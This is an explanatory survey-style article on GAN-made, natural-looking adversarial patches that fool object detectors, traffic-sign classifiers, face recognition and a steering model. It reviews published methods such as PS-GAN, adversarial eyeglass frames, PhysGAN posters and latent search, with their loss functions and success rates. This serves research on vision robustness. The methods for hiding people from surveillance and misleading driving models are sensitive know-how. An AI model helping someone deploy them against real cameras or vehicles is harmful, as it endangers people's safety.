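# Natural-Looking Adversarial Patches Made with Generative Adversarial Networks, and Why They Are Harder to Detect

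## Adversarial patches, object detectors and generative adversarial networks

An adversarial patch is a visible image, confined to one region of a scene, that an attacker has optimised to make a computer vision model fail. The attacker prints it and wears it, holds it up or sticks it to a surface. A surveillance system may then stop reporting the person who carries the patch, or a classifier may name an object that is not there. The best-known patches look like garish noise, and people notice them at once. Researchers have since made patches that look like a dog, a flower or a scrawl, often with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are neural networks that generate images. The natural look is meant to fool people, but automated filters that search images for patches also miss these patches more often than noisy ones.

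Adversarial patches grew out of work on much subtler attacks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different pictures. The usual method starts from an image $x$ and a wrong label $\hat{y}$, and looks for an altered image $\hat{x}$ that maximises $\log P(\hat{y}\mid\hat{x})$ subject to $\|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, which means that no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the two images look identical to a person, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces adversarial examples in these terms.

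### Why a printed attack needs large changes

An attack of this kind alters every pixel slightly, and *DPatch* (2018) argued that nobody can do that to the input of a web camera or a self-driving car. An attacker who uses a printed object controls only the pixels that the object fills.

An attacker restricted to a small part of the image must change each value there more, and a simple model gives an idea of how much. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the vulnerability to the largely linear way in which networks respond to their input. If the score is purely linear, $s=\sum_i w_i x_i$, moving every value by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction shifts it by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$, so tiny changes add up over the half million colour values of a modest image. If the weights are of similar size everywhere, an attacker who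 controls 5 percent of the image must change each value twenty times as much to produce the same shift. Real networks are not linear, so this factor is only a rough guide.

Printing and filming also call for larger changes, because the camera sees the print from an unknown distance and angle and in unknown light. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) handled this by optimising over a range of simulated views at once, a method called expectation over transformation. A classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle made this way as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. A wider range of views required a larger change. The average colour distance per pixel was 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ for flat images under rotation, rescaling, shifts, noise and changes of brightness, and about a hundred times as much, 5.9 × 10⁻³, for textures on simulated 3D objects. Even with the larger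 change, the attack worked in fewer views of the 3D objects (83.4 percent, against 96.4 percent for flat images).

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) gave up on invisibility, dropping the limit $\varepsilon$ and replacing part of the image. The classifier VGG16 classified a banana on a table as a banana with 97 percent confidence, but when their printed sticker was beside the banana, it classified the scene as a toaster with 99 percent confidence. Pasting in an ordinary picture of a toaster worked far less well, so the effect did not come from showing the model a toaster. They also doubted that disguise matters much, because many systems run without a person checking each input, and someone who does see the patch may take it for art.

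### How an object detector scores a scene

A classifier gives one label to a whole image. An object detector draws labelled boxes around the things it finds, and much of the patch literature attacks the YOLO family, which Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, introduced. YOLO divides the image into a grid, and each grid cell proposes several boxes. Every box carries an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object at all, and a set of class probabilities, which estimate what the object is if there is one. The final score is the product:

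$$\text{score(person)} = P(\text{object}) \times P(\text{person}\mid\text{object})$$

In the original design, objectness also reflects how well the box fits the object. A box with objectness 0.9 and person probability 0.8 scores 0.72, the product of the two, and the system keeps the box if its score is above a chosen threshold.

A hiding attack makes an object, usually a person, go undetected by forcing this score below the threshold. An appearing attack does the opposite and makes the detector mistake the patch itself for an object. Hiding is difficult because the detector predicts many boxes, and a single one above the threshold is enough to detect the person. YOLOv2 divides an image into cells 32 pixels square and predicts five boxes for each, so an image 416 pixels square gets 845 boxes. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, detectors are harder to evade than classifiers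 because they predict so many boxes at different scales.

An attacker can lower the objectness score, the class probability, or their product. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, tested all three options against YOLOv2 on a standard set of pedestrian photographs and measured recall, the share of people the detector still found. Recall was 87.14 percent with a control patch of random noise, 77.58 percent with the patch that lowered only class probability, 39.31 percent with the one that lowered the product, and 26.46 percent with the one that lowered only objectness. One problem with targeting class probability is that the detector tends to swap one label for another. One patch trained to lower the product came to look like a teddy bear to both people and the detector. Such a patch also transfers poorly to detectors not trained on that class.

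### The conventional patch objective

A conventional patch is the solution to an optimisation problem over its own pixels. For a hiding attack the problem is

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\,S\big(A(x,\delta,t)\big)\big]+\lambda\,TV(\delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is the patch, $x$ a photograph from a training collection, and $t$ a random transformation such as a rotation or a change of size or brightness. The operator $A$ transforms the patch and pastes it into the photograph. $S$ is the detector's score for the target, often the score of the strongest remaining box. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over photographs and transformations, so the optimiser favours a pattern that works on many people in many poses over one that fits a particular image. Brown and colleagues had used the same construction against classifiers, but they maximised the probability of "toaster"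 instead of minimising a score. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) still gives essentially this formula for its benchmark of 13 attacks on 11 detectors.

The detector stays fixed throughout. The optimiser computes how a small change in each patch pixel would affect the score, adjusts the pixels in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats.

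The second term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$TV(\delta)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(\delta_{i+1,j}-\delta_{i,j})^2+(\delta_{i,j+1}-\delta_{i,j})^2}$$

The smoothness term is zero for a uniform grey square and very high for a fine black-and-white checkerboard. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much smoothness matters relative to attack strength. Thys and colleagues added a third term that penalises colours an ordinary printer cannot reproduce.

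*Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner, 2022) describes the resulting patches as having "chaotic patterns, bright colors". They look more like random noise than like any real object, because the optimisation can change every pixel freely and nothing in the objective rewards resemblance to anything. If the score responds to a pixel in a roughly linear way, the best value for that pixel lies at one end of its range, which means full red, green or blue, alone or mixed. Total variation then merges the speckle into blobs and swirls, but it only compares neighbouring pixels, regardless of what they depict. A smooth, brightly coloured smear can score better on it than a sharp photograph of a dog, whose fur is full of small contrasts. Increasing $\lambda$ therefore makes the patch blurrier but does not make it look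 like a picture of something.

The oldest way to make a patch look more natural is to base it on an existing picture. Brown and colleagues limited how much each pixel could differ from a starting image, and in another experiment optimized the patch to resemble a tie-dye pattern in the shape of a peace sign. The peace-sign patch kept much of its effectiveness. But the attacker has to choose the picture beforehand, and any changes to it are still pixel noise.

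### Generative adversarial networks

A GAN offers a way to ask for "some picture of a dog" without saying which. The word "adversarial" in its name refers to a contest between two networks during training and has nothing to do with attacks on vision models. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the idea and compared it to counterfeiters and police. The generator $G$ receives a list of random numbers $z$, the latent vector, and turns it into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ receives an image and estimates the probability that it is a real one from the training collection. The two networks compete over a single value, which $D$ maximises and $G$ minimises. It averages over training images $x$ and random latent vectors $z$:

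$$V=\underset{x}{\text{mean}}\,\big\{\log D(x)\big\}\;+\;\underset{z}{\text{mean}}\,\big\{\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big\}$$

The first term is high when the discriminator classifies real images as real, and the second is high when it classifies generated images as fake. The discriminator is trained to raise both terms. The generator affects only the second, which it lowers by producing images that the discriminator classifies as real. If $D$ assigns real images a probability of 0.9 and generated ones 0.1, the value is $2\log 0.9\approx-0.21$. If the generator improves until $D$ assigns every image a probability of 0.5, the value falls to $2\log 0.5\approx-1.39$.

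Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this second figure is the optimum, reached when the generator reproduces the distribution of the training images exactly and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. The guarantee does not hold for actual neural networks, because the game is then neither convex for one player nor concave for the other (*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In practice, developers alternate small updates to the two networks and watch for problems. A common one is that the generator maps many different latent vectors to nearly the same image.

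A trained generator maps each vector in the latent space to an image. Moving gradually through that space changes the image gradually; Goodfellow and colleagues showed one handwritten digit turning into another along a straight line between two latent vectors. Almost all possible arrangements of pixels look like static, and the images a camera might record form a thin region among them, called the natural image manifold. *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (Hu, Kung and colleagues, 2021) bases its attack on the observation that a generator's outputs lie close to this region. One of the generators it uses, BigGAN, takes 120 numbers and a class label such as "dog" and returns an image of 128 by 128 pixels, or 49,152 colour values. An attacker who can choose only the 120 numbers cannot produce most of the noise patterns that an attacker who can set every pixel freely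 would find.

A generator only loosely guarantees realistic images. The guarantee weakens when the latent vector is far from the values used in training, and "natural" only means similar to the training images. Hu and colleagues, for example, also used a generator trained on anime characters. Attackers use generators in two ways. In joint training, the generator learns to produce realistic images and to fool the detector at the same time. In latent search, the attacker keeps a trained generator fixed and searches for a latent vector whose image fools the detector.

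### What the attacker knows, and how to measure the damage

Optimising a patch with either the conventional objective or its GAN versions ordinarily requires the detector's gradients, and so full access to the detector. NIST defines a white-box attack as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. It includes adaptive attacks, which also take account of any defence. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most submit images and see the outputs. Such an attacker can instead optimise a patch on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the real target. This often fails, and Thys and colleagues report that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, which has a quite different architecture. White-box results therefore describe the worst case for the defender, and are less informative about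 attackers who don't know which detector a camera uses.

The standard measure of damage is average precision (AP). A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps a true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the minimum is commonly 0.5, written AP@0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found. Lowering the score threshold step by step traces a curve of precision against recall, and AP is the area under that curve (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018, *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*). Many implementations first smooth the curve by giving each level of recall the best precision reached at that level or any higher one. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes this variant. Mean AP (mAP) averages AP over all classes,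 so it equals AP when "person" is the only class.

Suppose a test set contains four people. Without a patch, the detector returns five boxes, and the box with the third-highest score is a mistake. Precision at the four correct boxes is 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/5. Smoothing raises the third value to 4/5, so the average is 0.9, or an AP of 90. A person the detector never finds contributes zero to the average.

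| Condition | Boxes from highest to lowest score | Recall | AP | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | right, right, wrong, right, right | 100% | 90 | n/a |
| Plain grey patch | right, wrong, right, right | 75% | 62.5 | 25% |
| Adversarial patch | wrong, right, right | 50% | 33.3 | 50% |

Attack success rate here means the share of previously detected people whom the detector misses once the patch is added. The grey square is a control patch. It causes nearly half of the fall in AP just by covering part of each person, so without that row a reader would credit the whole fall to the optimised pattern.

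Published figures also depend on the choice of ground truth. Thys and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both used the detector's own output on the unpatched images, so the clean score is 100 by construction. Their AP scores are therefore not directly comparable with scores measured against boxes drawn by people.

### Three meanings of "natural"

No comparable convention exists for judging appearance. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) objected that researchers judged naturalness case by case, and collected human ratings and gaze recordings for driving scenes to assess it more systematically. Naturalness is hard to assess partly because the word covers three different properties.

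Hu and colleagues call a patch "naturalistic" if it resembles a real object or an ordinary picture. This is the property that a generator trained on photographs provides most directly.

A patch may instead blend with its surroundings. Such patches are modelled on military camouflage, which *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) discusses among earlier attacks, and they need not depict anything. A patch can look natural and still stand out, as a lifelike dog does on a grey wall. *Distillation-Enhanced Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2025) makes this criticism of dog patches, saying that they look natural but "still lack true stealthiness". Some GAN methods aim to make patches blend in. Pavlitskaya and colleagues describe one whose patches resemble transparent masks laid over the background.

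Finally, a patch may be plausible where it is placed. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) gives the example of patches in the form of QR codes. A QR code has high contrast and stands out from its surroundings, but few people would be surprised to see one on a poster. Plausibility depends on both the patch and its setting. A cartoon dog looks normal on a T-shirt, where people expect pictures, but would look very odd on a stop sign, even though the image would get the same score on any realism test applied to the patch alone.

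## Training the generator and the attack together

In joint training, the generator must still produce images that the discriminator classifies as real, but it is also penalized when the target model gets the right answer. *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early version called PS-GAN, on which several later methods build. PS-GAN attacks image classifiers, mainly ones that read traffic signs, so its effect is measured as lost accuracy rather than lost AP. Signs in many old cities already have scrawls and stickers on them, so Liu and colleagues reasoned that one more scrawl would look normal.

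### How PS-GAN makes a patch

The attacker first chooses an ordinary picture as the seed patch. For traffic signs, Liu and colleagues took seeds from QuickDraw, a public collection of 50 million doodles. The generator is a U-Net, a network that compresses an image and then expands it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the first half to the second. It returns an altered copy of the doodle, so it works more like a photo filter than a generator that starts from a latent vector. The only randomness comes from dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units in the network.

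An attention map then determines where the patch goes. PS-GAN computes it with Grad-CAM, a method for estimating which parts of an image a classifier relies on. Inside the classifier, each feature map $A^k$ is a coarse grid that records where a learned feature occurs in the image. Grad-CAM measures how strongly the score $y^c$ for class $c$ responds to each map, and adds the maps up with those weights:

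$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{uv}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad M=\max\Big(0,\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Here $u\times v$ is the size of the grid. Setting negative values to zero leaves only the regions that are evidence for the class. To check the map, Liu and colleagues trained the attack at 64 fixed positions and recorded how much the patch had to change before half of the attacks succeeded. The positions that needed the least change matched the bright areas of the map.

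PS-GAN pastes the altered doodle at the chosen position and passes the patched image to a discriminator and the target model. The discriminator receives the whole image, so it can penalise a patch that clashes with the sign around it. The target model classifies the same image. Gradients from both networks update the generator, while the target model stays fixed.

### What each part of the objective does

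Let $s$ be the seed, $G(s)$ the finished patch, $x$ the clean photograph, $\tilde{x}$ the photograph with the patch pasted in, and $y$ the correct label. PS-GAN solves

$$\min_G\max_D\; L_{\text{GAN}}+\lambda L_{\text{patch}}+\gamma L_{\text{adv}}$$

with

$$L_{\text{GAN}}=\mathbb{E}[\log D(s,x)]+\mathbb{E}[\log(1-D(s,\tilde{x}))],\quad L_{\text{patch}}=\mathbb{E}\,\|G(s)-s\|_2,\quad L_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}[\log P(y\mid\tilde{x})]$$

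The GAN loss trains the generator to produce patched signs that the discriminator cannot tell from untouched ones. The discriminator's real examples are signs with no patch, so this loss alone would favour a patch that vanishes into the sign. The patch-distortion loss keeps the patch close to the original doodle, which is visible by design, so the two losses conflict somewhat even without the attack. Liu and colleagues describe the distortion loss as also matching the patch to its surroundings, but the formula compares the patch only with the doodle, so any match with the background has to come from the discriminator.

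The attack loss is the logarithm of the probability that the target model gives to the correct label. It is −0.1 at a probability of 0.9 and −4.6 at 0.01, and it has no lower limit. The generator can therefore keep reducing its loss by lowering this probability, even when the model already misclassifies the sign. The weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ scale the distortion and attack terms relative to the GAN loss.

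The attacker needs access to the target model only during training. Afterwards the generator makes each patch in a single pass, which took 0.106 seconds for traffic signs and 0.111 seconds for ordinary photographs. Two conventional methods that optimise pixels took between 61 and 82 seconds per patch. These times exclude training the generator, so the saving matters mostly to an attacker who wants many different patches.

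### How well PS-GAN worked

Liu and colleagues measured accuracy without a patch, with the unaltered seed, and with the finished patch. The digital patches covered about 1.5 percent of the image.

| Test | No patch | Harmless seed patch | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, digital | 89.5% | 85.6% | 12.5% |
| ImageNet photographs, digital | 87.6% | 67.6% | 25.0% |
| One real traffic sign, printed patches | 86.7% | not reported | 17.2% |

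The seed patch serves as the control. On traffic signs, it accounts for 3.9 of the 77 points lost, so nearly all the damage came from the generator's changes. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the seed accounts for 20 of the 62.6 points, almost a third. The ImageNet test was also narrow, using only pictures of monkeys, dining tables, dogs and cats, with apples, oranges and baseballs as seeds. The harmless seeds may have done so much damage there because a classifier that labels a picture "orange" after someone has pasted an orange into it is partly right.

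For the printed test, Liu and colleagues photographed a "Speed Limit 20" sign from one, three and five metres and from five angles, then repeated this with four patches generated from doodles of an aircraft carrier. Accuracy fell sharply, to 17.2 percent, but the test used only one sign. It also didn't include printouts of the original doodles, so it can't show how much of the fall came from simply covering part of the sign. In the digital traffic-sign test, the conventional patch of Brown and colleagues was more effective, cutting accuracy to 4.7 percent. PS-GAN outperformed it only when the team loosened the limit on distortion and accepted a less natural patch.

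The patches also worked on classifiers they had not been trained against. Across all pairs of source and target models in the traffic-sign test, accuracy fell to between 1.6 and 37.5 percent. Patches trained on the large network VGG16 left VGG16 at 31.3 percent accuracy but reduced a small traffic-sign network, VY, to 1.6 percent. Liu and colleagues attribute this to VGG16's greater capacity. A simpler explanation fits their results at least as well. VY was probably just easier to fool, since it did badly against patches from every source.

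The design also works against classifiers newer than VGG16. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) kept the seed patch, the U-Net and the Grad-CAM placement, and attacked several current classifiers, including vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small tiles. The attack tries to make the classifier output a label chosen in advance. Against the transformer ViT-B/16, a patch covering about 2 percent of the image succeeded 98.4 percent of the time when placed using Grad-CAM, and 2.7 percent of the time at random positions. However, Grad-CAM does not always give the best position. Against ViT-B/32, a patch of the same size succeeded 98.0 percent of the time in the centre of the image and only 33.4 percent at the Grad-CAM position. The Grad-CAM map came from ResNet-50, which may rely on different regions of the image than the transformer does.

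### Eyeglass frames

In PS-GAN the attacker supplies the picture that the patch should resemble. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a discriminator to learn from examples what eyeglass frames should look like. The aim was to make frames that defeat face recognition and look like something a shop would sell. Sharif and colleagues had tried to define this look by rule, such as by holding some colour channels fixed or generating symmetrical patterns, with limited success. For the examples, they kept 8,340 clean pictures of glasses from 26,520 web search images and transferred the colours and textures to one standard frame shape. The method needs no attention map because glasses can sit in only one place on a face.

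They call the result adversarial generative nets. The generator turns a latent vector of 25 numbers into a frame pattern, and the discriminator compares that pattern with real ones. It never sees the face, so training rewards frames that look like a real product, whether or not they suit the wearer. The generator minimises

$$L_G-\kappa\sum_z L_F(x+G(z))$$

where $L_G$ is its ordinary GAN loss and $x+G(z)$ is a face wearing the generated glasses. For a wearer who wants to avoid recognition, $L_F$ is the total probability assigned to everybody else minus the probability $p$ assigned to the wearer. Probabilities add up to one, so this equals $1-2p$ and can never exceed 1. Unlike PS-GAN's attack loss, it offers almost nothing more to gain once recognition has failed.

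On digital images, the glasses prevented recognition every time against four face-recognition networks. They also made the two networks that could recognize 10 people mistake the wearer for a chosen other person every time, and did so 88 and 90 percent of the time with the two that could recognize 143. The control frames, from a generator trained only for realism, prevented recognition between 3 and 22 percent of the time and made the network mistake the wearer for the chosen person in at most about 1 percent of cases.

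Three members of the team then wore printed eyeglass frames. On average, the networks failed to recognise the wearers in 97 percent of video frames, compared with 67 percent for the team's earlier method, which optimised pixels directly. The natural-looking frames were also less conspicuous, according to a user study. Their greater success makes sense because the earlier method had to enforce smoothness and printable colours through separate penalties, whereas the generator learned from frames that already had printable colours.

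### Roadside posters

A steering model outputs an angle, so an attacker has no label to change. The attacker also needs one printed object to work in every frame as the car approaches. *PhysGAN* (Kong, Guo and colleagues, 2019) attacked such models by replacing a roadside advertisement with a nearly identical poster.

Their generator receives video. The convolutional layers of the steering model itself, which extract visual features, process a 20-frame stretch of driving, and the generator turns those features into a poster. The discriminator compares the poster with the original advertisement, without the surrounding street. A geometric mapping then fits the poster into the four corners of the sign in each frame, and the steering model processes the altered video. If $e$ measures how far its output has moved, the attack loss is

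$$L_{\text{adv}}=\beta\exp(-e/\beta)$$

which falls as the steering error grows. The slope of this curve is $\exp(-e/\beta)$ in size, so the pull of the attack is strongest at the start and fades to about a third of that when $e$ reaches $\beta$. The complete objective adds this loss, with a weight, to the usual GAN loss.

In the physical test, Kong and colleagues drove past a printed poster at 20 miles per hour and fed the recorded video to NVIDIA's Dave-2 steering model. An altered McDonald's advertisement caused steering errors of at most 5.4 degrees in the first 14 frames and 8.7 to 19.2 degrees in the last six, when the poster filled more of the view. With the original advertisement, the error never exceeded 1.5 degrees. The team had trained this copy of Dave-2 on videos of the same approach to the same sign, so the results apply to an attacker who knows both the model and the road.

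To see where such errors would lead, a human driver imitated them at 5 miles per hour. The car reached the kerb after ten seconds. The driver spent a full second applying the calculated error for each video frame, so the test only approximates a car that steers itself.

### Patches that blend into the background

PS-GAN's doodles and the eyeglass frames are meant to be seen and taken for something ordinary. Bai, Luo and Zhao (2021), in *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices*, instead tried to make a patch that viewers would not notice. Their method trains on a single photograph and makes patches for that photograph only.

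Grad-CAM again selects the position. A chain of generators, each with its own discriminator, then builds the patch from coarse to fine. The first pair works on a much reduced copy of the photograph, where only rough colours and shapes are visible. After training, its weights stay fixed. The next generator receives an enlarged version of the patch plus fresh random noise, and adds detail at a higher resolution. At every scale, the discriminator compares the patched photograph with the original. An earlier two-page version by Luo, Bai and Zhao (2020), *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image*, gave the discriminator only a region centred on the patch. In both versions, the discriminator can detect the patch by a visible border or a sudden change of colour, so the generator learns to avoid them.

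The loss at each scale has four terms:

$$L=L_{\text{adv}}+\alpha L_{\text{GAN}}+\beta L_{\text{rec}}+\gamma L_{\text{TV}}$$

The reconstruction term $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the squared difference between the patch and the piece of photograph it replaces. Bai and colleagues added it to stabilise training, because it keeps the generator's output close to a sensible image even when the discriminator's signal is poor. It works much like PS-GAN's distortion loss, but compares the patch with the background instead of the doodle. A total variation term again smooths the patch.

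Bai and colleagues tested this method on 100 ImageNet photographs, with patches covering less than 2 percent of each. The patches fooled Inception V3, the classifier they were trained against, 99.6 percent of the time, compared with 88.0 percent for PS-GAN and 56.9 percent for the patch of Brown and colleagues. The rates on other classifiers are harder to interpret. On GoogLeNet, every method scored between 97 and 99.5 percent, although the methods differ greatly and none of the new patches had been trained on that network. Such uniform success suggests that something other than the pattern contributed, perhaps simply covering the most important spot in the image. Bai and colleagues report no test with a plain control patch, which could settle this.

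In an online survey with 102 responses, participants marked the images in which they noticed a synthetic patch. They marked 37 percent of the images with the blended patches, 90 percent of those with PS-GAN patches, 94 percent of those with the patch of Brown and colleagues, and 12 percent of the untouched photographs. The comparison puts PS-GAN at a disadvantage, because it was designed for scrawls on street signs and its patches were pasted onto photographs of cats and tables. Still, copying a natural-looking seed did not make its patches hard to notice.

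The patches blended in less well once they were printed and placed on real traffic signs. They fooled the classifier in 60 of 162 photographs, or 37 percent. The discriminator had matched each patch to one photograph of the sign, but the team took the test photographs on another day and from several angles and distances.

### Why realism and attack strength pull in different directions

All these methods add a realism loss to an attack loss and rely on one generator being able to reduce both. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) tested how compatible the two losses are. They generated whole images rather than patches, but trained the generator in the same way. At each training step, they computed the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the two losses. The cosine is 1 when both losses push the generator in the same direction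 and −1 when they push it in opposite directions. Random directions in a network this large would give a value very close to 0. When training started from scratch, the cosine drifted towards −1.

A short calculation shows what this does. Let $g_r$ and $g_a$ be the gradients of the realism and attack losses, with cosine $c$, and let the generator take a small step of size $\eta$ against their sum. The realism loss then changes by approximately

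$$-\eta\left(\|g_r\|^2+c\,\|g_r\|\,\|g_a\|\right)$$

Suppose $c=-0.8$, the realism gradient has length one, and the attack gradient has length three. The realism loss changes by $-\eta(1-2.4)=+1.4\eta$, so the images become less realistic. The attack loss falls by $6.6\eta$. If both gradients have length one, each loss falls by $0.2\eta$. At $c=-1$, two equally long gradients cancel and the generator stops improving at either task.

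The attack objective usually dominates the realism objective because it is easier to satisfy. Images that fool a classifier exist throughout the space of possible images, but realistic images occupy only a thin region of it, so from almost any starting point the nearest image that fools the classifier is unrealistic. Dunn and colleagues report that simply adding the two losses crippled training. They also saw the attack gradient dominate. The share of misclassified images quickly rose to almost 100 percent, but the images were noticeably unrealistic.

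The discriminator also makes training harder because it keeps changing. If the generator produces a texture that fools the target, the discriminator learns that real images lack it, and the generator has to produce a different one. An ordinary GAN is already hard to keep in balance, and here the generator is also trained against a third network, the target. Pavlitskaya and colleagues got highly distorted patches when they first applied joint training to an object detector.

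Researchers have found several ways to limit the conflict between realism and the attack. Sharif and colleagues first train the generator on realism alone, so that the attack starts from realistic images. Dunn and colleagues found that the two gradients conflict much less after such pretraining. Sharif and colleagues also shrink the longer gradient to the length of the shorter before taking a weighted average. This prevents the attack from dominating merely because its gradient is larger, but the weights can still favour it. For example, if the attack is weighted three times as heavily as realism, realism deteriorates whenever the cosine between the gradients is below −1/3. Dunn and colleagues instead reduce the reward for an image that already fools the target, and leave the attack out at randomly chosen steps so that realism can recover. The supplement to *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating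 Adversarial Patches* (2019) lists more general measures, including normalisation layers and a form of GAN whose discriminator estimates a distance between real and generated images instead of a probability. These measures stabilise the training of the generator against the discriminator, but do not reduce the conflict with the attack.

With such measures, training can be steady. Liu and colleagues report that PS-GAN's attack strength settled after about 200 passes through the data, while that of two conventional methods kept fluctuating. Keeping the images realistic is harder. Dunn and colleagues trained a pretrained BigGAN further to produce images that a classifier would assign to a chosen wrong class. The Inception Score of its images, an automatic measure of quality, typically fell from 70 to 12. They speculated that much longer training would restore some of the realism. Sharif and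 colleagues, by contrast, allowed at most one pass through the data when generating eyeglasses, because longer runs gave conspicuous frames. They also found that frames were more conspicuous when trained to fool an additional network that detects adversarial inputs.

### Doing without the moving discriminator

Some recent methods keep a trainable generator but replace the discriminator with fixed measures of appearance. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites conflicting gradients and unstable training as reasons for doing so. Its patches form a thin ring along the edge of a traffic sign, which leaves a GAN little room to reconcile stealth with attack strength. The loss compares the ring's colour and texture with those of the sign. The texture term has little weight until the colours nearly match, and it is also phased in gradually during training so that it doesn't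 block the attack early on. Kazoom and colleagues likewise dropped the discriminator from PS-GAN's loss. They compare the generated patch with the seed patch, both pixel by pixel and through the internal features of a fixed image classifier.

Fixed measures of naturalness do not change during training, which removes one source of instability, but the attack's objective still conflicts with them. They also cannot learn from thousands of examples what glasses or graffiti generally look like, as a discriminator can. A formula can check narrower properties, such as whether a patch has the same colours as a sign or stays close to a given picture.

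*AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (Claudel, Guo and Xing, 2026) describes two ways to attack systems that find the same person in footage from different cameras. The first trains a GAN jointly on realism and attack, with essentially the objective used since 2019. The second takes a pretrained diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, and trains a separate network to shift the compressed representation from which the model decodes its final image. Because the diffusion model's weights never change, the attack cannot erode what the model has learned about realistic images.

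A large shift can still make the output less realistic, and the constraint weakens the attack. Claudel and colleagues measured how highly the system ranked other photographs of the same person. Against the model used in training, their natural-looking patch cut this score from 90 to 5 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for an unconstrained patch and 75 percent for a random one. On a model not used in training, the unconstrained patch again reached 0.4 percent, but the natural-looking patch only lowered the score from 72 to 43 percent.

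## Searching a pretrained generator for a patch that works

Latent search leaves the generator's weights unchanged, so it avoids the damage that joint training can do to them. The attacker also needs no discriminator, and often does not need to train a GAN, because trained generators are free to download. The best-known version, which Hu and colleagues published in 2021, is designed to hide people from object detectors. Its patches appear in later benchmarks under the name GNAP.

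### One round of the search

The search starts with a random latent vector $z$, whose coordinates follow a standard normal distribution, the same one that supplied latent vectors during the generator's training. The generator turns $z$ into an image $G(z)$, which at this stage is an ordinary generated picture of a dog. Hu and colleagues use the detector itself to find the people in a batch of photographs, and paste the image onto each person's clothing. They run the detector again on the altered photographs $x'_1,\dots,x'_N$ and compute

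$$L(z)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\big[P_j(\text{object})\,P_j(\text{person}\mid\text{object})\big]+\lambda\,TV(G(z))$$

where $j$ runs over the boxes in photograph $x'_i$. Apart from having $G(z)$ in place of a free patch $\delta$, this is the conventional objective. Using only the highest-scoring box in each photograph saves computation. If two people score 0.8 and 0.6, the search at first works only on the person at 0.8, and turns to the other once the first score has dropped below 0.6.

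In a conventional attack, the gradient stops at the pixels of the patch. Here it continues back through the generator to the latent vector. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_z L=J^{\top}\,\nabla_P L,\qquad J=\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial z}$$

where $\nabla_P L$ is the gradient with respect to the patch's colour values. For BigGAN, $J$ is a table with 49,152 rows and 120 columns that records how each colour value responds to each latent number. A small change $\Delta z$ alters the picture by about $J\Delta z$, so at any moment the patch can move in at most 120 independent directions out of 49,152. A pixel-by-pixel optimiser would add speckle, but nearly all speckle lies outside those directions, and multiplying by $J^{\top}$ discards it.

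The update is a step against the gradient, followed by clipping:

$$z_t=\kappa\big(z_{t-1}-\eta\,\nabla_z L\big),\qquad \kappa(z)_i=\min\big(\max(z_i,-\tau),\,\tau\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\tau$ is the largest absolute value any coordinate may take. Hu and colleagues print a plus sign before the gradient, but the step has to subtract the gradient because they are minimising the loss.

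For example, suppose a latent vector has two numbers, $(0.9,-0.3)$, with gradient $(-4,2)$, step size 0.1 and clipping threshold 1. Subtracting a tenth of the gradient gives $(1.3,-0.5)$, which is then clipped to $(1.0,-0.5)$. To a first approximation, the full step would have lowered the loss by 2.0, while the clipped step lowers it by 0.8. Keeping the first coordinate within bounds therefore cuts the expected reduction in loss for this round by more than half.

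The search then generates a new image from the updated vector and repeats the process with other photographs. It can succeed even though it adjusts so few numbers. One dog patch reduced the AP of the detector YOLOv4-tiny to 8.67, compared with 64.74 for a plain grey patch.

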